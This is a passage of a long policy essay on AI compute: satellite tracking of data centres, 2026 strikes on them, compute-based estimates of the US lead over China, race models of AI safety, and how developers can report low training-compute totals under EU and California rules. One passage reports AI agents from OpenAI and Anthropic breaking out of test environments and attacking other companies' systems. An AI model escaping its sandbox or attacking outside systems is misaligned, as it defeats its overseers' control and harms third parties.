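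The database has large gaps. In December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Sites below 100 megawatts are easily missed, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, but misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Its analysts once mistook condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an implausible 1.5 gigawatts. Specialists also disagree. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI ranked Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana as the first to reach a gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

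Anyone can download Epoch AI's (2025) database for free, along with the satellite images Epoch AI commissioned, whereas SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, according to FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. A major power with its own satellites gains little from either, while a small group with no satellites or analysts saves more work, though local news also covers the largest sites. Neither learns what workloads the data centres run. Epoch AI says it often can't tell who uses a data centre or how much of it they use, because the rental contracts are secret.

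### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon divides each region into zones so that customers can survive the loss of one, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE. The sites were still offline six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that some customers lost data permanently.

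Data centres became targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine in the autumn. On 23 September, a Russian attack destroyed the hosting company MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv. According to Stokel-Walker, only about one customer in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved computers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The last was in Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. Mint reports that the three sites housed supercomputers built from Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace under export controls. It also reports that Ukraine later hit a data centre that the Russian bank Sberbank was building.

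Neither Tom's Hardware nor Mint traces the choice of these targets to a compute disclosure or a public database. This is only weak evidence that disclosure played no part, since armies rarely explain how they find their targets. But Amazon's secrecy didn't protect it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) says the company doesn't usually reveal even how many data centres it has, and quotes an academic who says such buildings are hard to hide.

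Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck the site in Bahrain because it ran computing for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. A military contractor told reporters that classified work of that kind stays in facilities on American soil, though less sensitive data might have been at the sites. If he is right, Iran attacked at least partly because it was mistaken about what the building was used for.

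Public images played a more visible part in a threat Iran made on 3 April, in a video about the Stargate site in the UAE. The video zoomed in on an apparently empty patch of desert on Google Maps, then switched to what Republic World's *'Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google'* calls a simulated night-vision view of the complex. In the caption, Iran boasted that nothing stayed hidden from it. Iran used the public map to suggest that it knew more than the map showed, although the project's backers had already advertised the project.

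In September, Reuters reported that the UAE was replacing the planned ten-square-mile campus with smaller, hardened sites (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). Dispersal makes a single attack less damaging, but outside observers are most likely to miss smaller sites. On 30 November, the head of Iran's security council made a further threat against American-linked data centres in the region, in case of new American strikes (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*).

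All these attacks damaged buildings, so they offer little evidence about the theft of model weights, for which a site's address matters less and its workload matters more. They do suggest that the location of a very large site is no longer secret. Disclosing a national or company-wide compute total adds almost nothing to the danger of physical attack.

### How a compute total becomes a lead in months

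Compute totals matter more in the argument over how far the United States is ahead of China. Capability tests are one way to measure that lead. An article in the newsletter ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. The article suggests adding roughly two months, because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

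Compute is another measure, and it depends less on when companies choose to publish. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP calculates from the past relationship between compute and capability that this advantage should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. Chinese developers then recover about 6.5 of those months by distilling American models.

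A ratio of 16 is four doublings, so IFP's figures imply that each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

If Chinese developers had twice as much compute as IFP estimates, the ratio would be 8 and the lead due to compute would fall to about 10 months. If they had half as much, the lead would rise to about 16 months. Outside estimates of a company's chips are commonly off by a factor of two, which here changes the estimated lead by about three months either way.

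Three months is a lot in this debate. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the lead limits how much democracies can slow down, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake American companies if they slowed by more than their lead. On this view, a published compute total helps to determine how much caution is possible.

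Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to allow a slowdown. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that the implicit one is "the larger, the better". If so, disclosing a wider lead might not lead to a slowdown. She also describes how indirect measures of compute mislead people. Some Americans think China will win the AI race because it generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of that electricity, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips.

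The ChinaTalk article draws a less worrying conclusion from the same compute gap. Because each step in capability takes several times more compute, American developers could give up a large share of what they have and lose comparatively little ground. By IFP's figures, giving up half would shorten the 13-month lead by about three months. Chinese developers would also slow down because they would have fewer new American models to learn from through distillation, though the article calls the evidence on distillation scarce. Both arguments are weakest where they convert chips into months, because they assume that the historical relationship between the two still holds.

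American disclosure would give Beijing the exact American total, but Washington would still have to guess at Chinese compute, which is the less certain part of the ratio. Chinese compute includes smuggled chips and, as 80,000 Hours describes, a great deal of capacity rented in Southeast Asia, the practice that the November export rule targets.

### A race in which knowledge raises the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to examine whether rivals behave more dangerously when they know each other's strength. It models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest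 score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

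How careful the winner is depends on what the teams know. With n teams, the three cases work out as follows, with s never above 1:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, all choose s = μ ÷ (e × n).
- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c ÷ (e × n − e + 1). Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak ones gamble.
- If everyone knows everything, the winner chooses s = (its lead over the second team) ÷ e.

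In the last case, if the leader is too careful, the second team can overtake it by taking fewer precautions. The leader therefore reduces its own precautions until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the second team. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader settles on a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it takes full precautions.

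The overall chance of disaster is the average over all the capabilities the teams might have. The table applies the paper's formulas to some sample values. A higher μ means skill matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
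| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The column in which nobody knows anything is always the safest. In 2013 the paper argued that this case was realistic because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A developer today at least knows what chips it has, so the useful comparison for compute disclosure is between the last two columns.

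Publicity makes a race between bitter rivals more dangerous. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner can emerge simply because the second team is close behind the first, which is more likely than all the teams being weak, the condition required when capabilities are private. At lower enmity, publicity can reduce the danger, as in the third row, where it falls from 56 to 42 per cent. The paper's abstract states without qualification that more knowledge means more danger, but its text includes this exception. With five teams and a modest role for skill, publicity makes almost no difference, because the crowded race is already very dangerous.

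### Adding luck to the race

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the earlier assumptions, reduced the race to two states and made winning a matter of probability. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, then

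P(state 1 wins) = e^(m·k₁) ÷ (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity, and m is what the paper calls decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.2 wins about 60 per cent of the time when m is 2, and 88 per cent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, luck no longer affects who wins, and the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Whether publicity helps depends on decisiveness, or how much a small lead settles. When decisiveness is low, neither side gains much by cutting corners, and states that discover they are far behind stop taking risks, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. When it is high, two states that discover they are close have a strong reason to sacrifice safety. In the paper's main simulation, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge stops being safer at a decisiveness of about 6.

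That threshold depends on one set of invented values, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than any specific number. With the same values and no role for luck, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a disaster risk of about 49 per cent whether knowledge is private or public.

In both models, enmity raises the danger, and the most dangerous public race is between near equals. But their advice differs. Armstrong and colleagues lean towards secrecy except in races with low enmity and little role for skill. Emery-Xu and colleagues favour openness early in a technology's development, when progress is uncertain, and secrecy near the finish. They also consider races in which the loser's experiments can cause a disaster too, which the earlier model excludes. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, so it takes less care. This version is probably closer to the present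 situation, because several AI developers run risky experiments at once.

It is a matter of judgement how decisive the AI race is. In 2023, Emery-Xu and colleagues warned against treating progress as rapid and certain, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Anthropic's recent warning to its investors makes that advice harder to rely on. Compute measures a lead well only if more of it reliably produces better models. But if a lead in resources reliably turns into victory, the race is decisive, and publishing the resources of close rivals does the most harm in that kind of race.

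By this reasoning, the riskiest comparison may be between American companies. Chinese developers are well behind, with a 16-fold gap in compute, and the models predict that a large, visible gap makes a race less dangerous. But Epoch AI's middle estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 differ by only about 10 per cent. Exact figures could confirm to both companies that they are nearly level, though each presumably suspects this already.

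### The case for letting rivals see

States have often raced against rivals that were weaker than they believed. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode to illustrate their model and argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the build-up. Similarly, Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

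The same paper offers the Soviet satellite Sputnik as a counterexample. Its public launch in October 1957 showed the Americans that they were narrowly behind, and they rushed to launch their own within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. The paper chose these cases to illustrate its model, so they fit it neatly but don't test it. The missile build-up was also more about the number of weapons than about cutting corners on safety.

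AI had its own scare in January 2025, when DeepSeek released a strong model with a claimed training cost of $6 million. Many Americans concluded that China had caught up, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. Almost two years later, 80,000 Hours puts Chinese models about six months behind. Reliable figures for Chinese compute might have calmed the reaction. But Qian notes that published tests have consistently shown China behind, and the fear has persisted. People who worry that the tests miss a hidden advantage could worry that a compute report misses it too.

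Better information could help more by making agreements possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the weaker state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer, but when the rewards of winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two states falls within certain ranges. Both states therefore need a reasonably good estimate of that gap to tell whether a deal is possible.

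In the race model, two rival states can both gain by taking full precautions, but the laggard would be tempted to cheat. In a race without luck between states with an enmity of 0.5 and a known gap of 0.2, the leader's expected payoff in equilibrium is 0.4 and the laggard's is 0.2, because a disaster is likely. If both took full precautions, the leader would still win and receive 1, and the laggard would receive 0.5. But the laggard could then win the race by lowering its safety level to just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.5 to nearly 0.8.

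The leader can trust the agreement only if it would notice cheating in time to respond. Regular reports on how rivals divide their compute might provide that warning, but a model in which everyone chooses once, at the same time, can't represent this benefit. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave agreements that let states respond to each other's conduct to future work. The reports would help only if they were believable. They would also do little between the bitterest enemies, because at an enmity of 1 the laggard's payoff is zero whether the leader succeeds or a disaster happens, so it has no reason to sign.

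## How can an operator report a low figure without lying?

Every compute threshold depends on rules about which operations to count. Where the rules are vague, an operator can pick the reading that gives the smallest total and report it without lying. The readings differ enough to determine whether a model falls under the law.

### One model, four totals

Suppose a company uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and 2 × 10^24 for post-training, which later teaches the model to follow instructions and reason. It also uses 3 × 10^24 to generate training data with another model, and 4 × 10^24 on training runs that it abandons because of disappointing results.

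| What the company counts | Total (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.7 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and post-training | 0.9 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, plus data generation | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| The same, plus abandoned runs | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

All four numbers are true. Epoch AI says Biden's executive order added pre-training and post-training compute together, which would put this model at 0.9 × 10^25. But Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, thought it unclear whether the order counted fine-tuning, a common kind of post-training. If specialists read the rule differently, a company's lawyers could have defended either figure.

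The choice mattered less when the EU drafted its AI Act because, according to Epoch AI, pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. In the invented example, pre-training makes up 44 per cent of all the compute the company used.

Abandoned runs are the most disputed item. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want developers to count them. Developers often train several versions of a model and release the best one, so the discarded versions contribute to the choice. If those versions didn't count, a company that trained five at 4 × 10^24 FLOP each could report 4 × 10^24 for a project that used 2 × 10^25. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, however, recommends leaving discarded branches out.

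The industry's position has some merit, because regulators use the threshold as a rough sign of capability, and a run that crashed in its first week because of a software fault didn't make any model more capable. But the operator decides which runs to call abandoned, so a regulator who mainly wants a figure that is hard to manipulate should count those runs and accept that the total will overstate what some models can do.

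### Compute spent on other models

Distillation can produce much larger differences, because the small "student" model benefits from computation that went into the larger "teacher" before the student's training began. Epoch AI separates the compute used to train the teacher, to generate the teacher's outputs for the student, and to train the student. It says current policies typically count only the compute used to train the student.

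Suppose a teacher model uses 400 billion parameters per token and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Running 4 trillion tokens through it, at two operations per parameter per token, takes 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a student with 50 billion parameters on the same tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer could report 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP for the student alone, 4.4 × 10^24 if it includes running the teacher, or 5.4 × 10^25 if it also includes training the teacher. The largest figure is 45 times the smallest.

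If a company distils ten students from one teacher and adds all of the teacher's training compute to each student's total, it counts that training ten times, although it ran it only once. An auditor who compared the sum of those totals with the capacity of the company's chips might find more compute than the chips could have supplied.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume reusing an existing model cuts the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and adjust the new model's total upward accordingly. The student above would then count as up to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the European threshold. The same adjustment would apply to kickstarting and reincarnation, in which developers use an older system to speed up the reinforcement learning of a new one. This method would be easy to apply, but they acknowledge that their estimates of the savings come from experiments that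 were not designed to measure them.

Synthetic data raises a similar difficulty, and it includes more than text. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, was trained partly in practice environments that other models had built, including the tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite existing data. Reinforcement learning often depends on a reward model, a separate model that grades answers, and a laboratory may generate millions of answers to train one. Epoch AI says that regulators' totals leave this compute out, although OpenAI's researchers said reward models contributed to their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

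### Building on an old model

A developer whose model is below the threshold can also continue to train it. In an example from Pistillo and Villalobos, a company wants a stronger model and would cross the threshold if it trained one from scratch. Instead, it fine-tunes its old model on general data, using less compute than the threshold. If the law treats the fine-tuning as a separate activity, the company reports two figures that are each below the threshold, even though their sum is above it.

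They propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. In the data they examined, fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement in performance, about 2 per cent, once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute. That cut-off now looks too high. A company with a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP could add 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP of fine-tuning, just under 15 per cent, and still report 9.5 × 10^24 when the true total was 1.09 × 10^25. OpenAI's o1 probably made its large gains with less extra training than the cut-off.

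Model expansion means enlarging a trained model, for example by adding layers, and training the bigger version. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76 per cent of the compute needed to train the same model from scratch, and want regulators to correct for it. Suppose a developer reports 6 × 10^24 FLOP for an expanded model. Training it from scratch would have taken 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP if expansion saved 20 per cent, and 2.5 × 10^25 if it saved 76 per cent. These figures fall on either side of the European threshold, so the correction is too imprecise to show whether the model should count as above it.

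Even a complete training total doesn't include the compute a model uses when it answers. Developers can improve answers by letting a model reason at length or by having it attempt a problem many times and choosing the best result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is economical usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

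By the first of those estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26, but each answer would cost hundreds of times more. Most customers wouldn't pay that, though a company working on a few hard research problems of its own might. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to take inference compute into account, but a developer can't know before release how much of it people will use.

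### Two ways of counting the same run

Suppose everyone agrees on what to include. The result still depends on how the developer measures it. The hardware method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve. The invented company could have done its pre-training on 4,000 H100s in 51 days. Those chips could have carried out 1.74 × 10^25 FLOP in that time at their 16-bit peak speed. The table shows how the total changes with the assumed utilisation, with post-training held at 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

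| Assumed utilisation | Pre-training (FLOP) | With post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.52 × 10^25 | 0.72 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 0.70 × 10^25 | 0.90 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 0.87 × 10^25 | 1.07 × 10^25 |

An outsider can check the number of chips and the dates against invoices and contracts. But the utilisation figure comes from the operator's own software, and in this case a change of ten percentage points is enough to move the model across the European threshold.

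A company can also understate its total by using the wrong peak speed. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak is the same speed as 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak. A company that took the 20 per cent from one document and the 16-bit peak from another would report half its true total, possibly by mistake.

The parameter method uses the formula given earlier, six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 11.7 trillion training tokens comes to 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer doesn't need to know the utilisation, but the formula has to suit the model's design. It also ignores some operations, including those that relate each token to the earlier ones, which take a lot of compute in long texts.

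The two methods can give different totals even when both are right. Training software adjusts the parameters using intermediate results from running the text through the model. Storing all these results takes a lot of memory, so engineers often discard some and recalculate them later. If they recalculate all of them, each token takes eight operations per parameter instead of six. The chips then carry out a third more operations than the formula gives, or 9.3 × 10^24 for this pre-training run. With post-training, the company's total would be 1.13 × 10^25 counting the chips' operations and 0.9 × 10^25 using the formula.

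The Frontier Model Forum excludes recomputation from its compute totals, and Casper and colleagues list this exclusion as a loophole. The Forum's rule seems better than counting recomputation, which saves memory but doesn't improve the model. Counting it would give the same model a higher total if it were trained on chips with less memory. The rule has to be explicit, because engineers quote utilisation both with and without the repeated operations.

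*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both figures so that regulators can investigate large discrepancies. Double reporting would make understatement harder, since a company would have to adjust its chip records and its model's description to match. But because recomputation alone can cause a gap of up to a third, the regulator would also have to ask how much recomputation the company used.

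### What the EU counts, and when developers must notify it

The preamble to the AI Act defines the total as the compute used in activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under this definition, the invented model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so its developer has to notify the Commission. The preamble doesn't settle whether abandoned runs count. The company intended them to improve the model, but nothing from them reached a product.

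The JRC study proposes counting by default all compute that contributes directly to parameter updates in a deployed model, with exclusions only under stated criteria. On a plain reading, that leaves out abandoned runs. The study warns that any such definition may not last. Each one encourages designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose, and the study's own recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

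The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers choose their estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. Several assumptions about utilisation may be defensible within that margin, and a company near the threshold has a reason to choose the lowest.

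A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. Erben and colleagues argue that the developer normally knows this before training begins, because nobody commits so much money to chips without a plan. They estimate that it knows one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, but they also recommend a first notice when the company allocates the chips, typically three to four weeks before the run. The developer would send further notices after training and when the model is finished. It would state the expected training duration, the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the model's basic dimensions, which is enough for an official to redo the compute calculation.

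Advance notice relies on a forecast, and an honest forecast can be too low. If the invented company planned no data generation, it might expect to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total and send no notice. If it decided months later to double its post-training, it would expect to use 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the two-week notice period would start then. Some developers now update their models so often that there is hardly a final version to measure.

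The JRC study recommends reviewing the threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 FLOP, so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. It also describes an option to set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Every developer's duties would then depend on whether the largest developer reported honestly. If that developer reported 5 × 10^26 FLOP for a run of 10^27, the threshold would fall from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, and smaller companies with runs between those two thresholds would have to comply.

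Even if an operator reports a low compute total, the European Commission can still classify its model as a systemic risk on other grounds. That power matters most for distilled models, where the compute figure is least informative.

### California's 10^26 line

California's SB 53 is more explicit about later training than Biden's order was. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change. That closes much of the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos found in the federal order. But the definition doesn't mention data generation, abandoned runs or teacher models. If every amount in the invented example were ten times larger, the company could argue that its total was 9 × 10^25 operations, although its chips had carried out 1.6 ×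 10^26.

Distillation is less of a problem under this law, which covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, whether or not it released the model. A company with an unreleased teacher model above that threshold is therefore a "frontier developer", however small the student models it sells.

The Department of Technology has to review these definitions every year and send its recommendations to the legislature, the first by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These aims are hard to reconcile with a complete count. A total that covers only pre-training is the simplest to forecast but also the easiest to keep small. Including abandoned runs would make the total harder to reduce, but an outsider would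 struggle to tell which runs belonged to which model.

The wording of a definition can keep an important event out of a report, just as it can keep compute out of a total. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that SB 53 set a high bar for the incidents developers must report. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, and he asked how to extend the reporting duty to cases like these.

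The main proposals of the report, published on 18 November (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026), include state safety standards, independent testing throughout development and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Developers would also have to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California would need a new counting rule for that figure, and would have to decide, for example, whether an engineer who asks a model to fix some training code is automating AI development.

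### Seven principles for a stricter count

Casper and colleagues wrote their principles to make totals harder to manipulate without discouraging safety work. The table applies them to the invented company.

| Principle | What it would mean for the invented company |
|---|---|
| Count all the costs and compute that a project uses | It reports 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, including data generation and abandoned runs |
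| Leave out free, open resources made by others | If it started from a downloaded model, it doesn't count that model's training |
| Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | It can subtract the compute spent on teaching the model to refuse criminal requests |
| Allow reasonable estimates | If it bought its synthetic data from another company's model, it can estimate the compute from the price |
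| Require an itemised report that auditors can check | It lists each amount separately and justifies every estimate and exemption |
| Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute | It has to comply if it passes either one |
| Update thresholds and standards regularly | It may face new rules every three or six months |

Two of the exemptions need limits. A developer could release a half-finished model openly, download it again and claim that the training done so far no longer counts. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released in, say, the six months before the project began. The exemption for safety work is harder to police because much of what makes a model safer also makes it more useful, so a company could describe ordinary post-training as risk reduction.

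Separate thresholds for spending and compute help because a company can trade one for the other. It can pay people to write data, which is expensive but uses no compute, or have machines write it, which is cheap but uses a lot. If a law applies only to companies that pass both thresholds, a company can avoid it by keeping either figure low. ARI's August blueprint requires both, as did the main test in SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

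An earlier draft of SB 1047 would also have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. A developer would have gained nothing under that test by moving compute between categories. But the developer would have had to predict the model's performance before training it, which is much harder than predicting compute, and legislators removed the clause.

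The itemised report is the most useful of the seven proposals because it lists the four amounts separately. A regulator can then calculate the total under any rule, and can change the rule later without asking for the data again. Some judgement would still be needed, because basic research often benefits several models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity about which model it belongs to is unavoidable.

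### DeepSeek's $6 million and Anthropic's 10^26

The $5.6 million training cost that alarmed investors in January 2025 is the best-known low figure in the industry. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the 2.79 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time used for its V3 model by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it without that qualification.

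Two estimates of the compute behind the price are consistent. V3 uses 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reported chip-hours give the same total if the chips ran at about a third of their 16-bit peak speed, which is typical. This agreement supports the figure for the final run, but it doesn't show how many runs came before it.

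Casper and colleagues object that V3 also learned from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose development cost is missing from the total. They conclude that the true cost was much greater than $6 million. R1 is unlikely to account for most of the difference, because DeepSeek built it on V3's base model and the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero was cheap by comparison. The earlier research probably cost more, but DeepSeek gave no figure for it.

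Anthropic's figure is vaguer. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models had used less than 10^26 FLOP, but he gave no totals for individual models and didn't explain how he had counted. He also cited a California review, most likely Newsom's November report.

Anthropic had made a similar statement before. In a note reproduced by Willison (2025), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, says Anthropic put the training bill for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the low tens of millions of dollars and told him that the system "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model". The two claims are consistent, since 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation. But both came from Anthropic, and "considered" does not specify whose counting rule it was using.

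McCandlish's statement is harder to interpret because Anthropic now has so many chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity for the end of 2025 could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 25 days. If most Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, either final training runs take up a small part of Anthropic's compute, or his count leaves out a lot of what went into the models, or both. Experiments, data generation and unreleased teacher models could use a great deal of compute without appearing in any product's total.

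This kind of understatement would give Anthropic little legal advantage in California, because "most" suggests that at least one model was above 10^26, and one is enough to make its developer subject to SB 53. The statement also doesn't cover the European threshold, which is ten times lower.

### Telling efficiency from gaming

A low total may mean that a company has found a better method. One way to tell is to look at all the GPU-hours behind a model, including those outside the counted categories. The GPU-hours needed to reach a given level of ability fall if the developer has become more efficient, but not if it has only moved work into uncounted categories. Suppose the invented company replaced 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training with the same amount of extra data generation. Its total for pre-training and post-training would fall from 9 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, but its chips would do as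 much work as before.

Companies can distill models for ordinary engineering reasons or to stay below a threshold. Small models are faster and cheaper to run, which is why Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. The GPU-hours would look the same whatever the motive. Internal documents, such as a training plan that bases the length of a run on the legal limit, would be better evidence.

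Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. This would flag real breakthroughs as well as misleading totals, and DeepSeek's V3 would have been an obvious candidate. The false alarms may be worth having, because a regulator who wants to find dangerous models should examine a very capable one below the threshold whatever the reason for its low total, even though that reason matters when deciding whether to punish anyone.

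Neither Casper and colleagues nor Pistillo and Villalobos document a developer that stopped just short of a threshold. They argue from the incentive to do so, as does the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote. She thinks the European rule encourages companies to optimise models to fall below the threshold without making them less dangerous. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to be above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that many developers had been willing to cross it. This is weak evidence that developers don't avoid thresholds, because the European duties didn't apply until August 2025.

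Economists who study tax avoidance look for an unusual number of people reporting incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. The same method could work for training runs if the compute totals were accurate enough. Epoch AI's most confident estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so it can't reliably distinguish a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP from one at 2 × 10^25. Regulators would need exact totals from developers on both sides of the threshold, but those just below it don't have to notify anyone.

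## Who can see a training run spread over several clouds, companies or countries?

A developer that counts honestly knows how much compute went into a model, but the companies that supply the chips may not. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and rents the chips from three cloud companies, using 4 × 10^25 at each. The total is above California's threshold of 10^26, so the developer has to comply with the law. But each cloud company sees only a third of the run and can't tell that its customer has passed the threshold. The same problem arises when subsidiaries of one group each carry out a stage of the training, or when the work moves between countries whose regulators don't share their records.

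Developers often have innocent reasons to spread work across several suppliers, and a shortage of chips is enough of one. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI. Under a threshold that applies to the model, a developer that splits the work still has the same duty, but no outsider can check the total.

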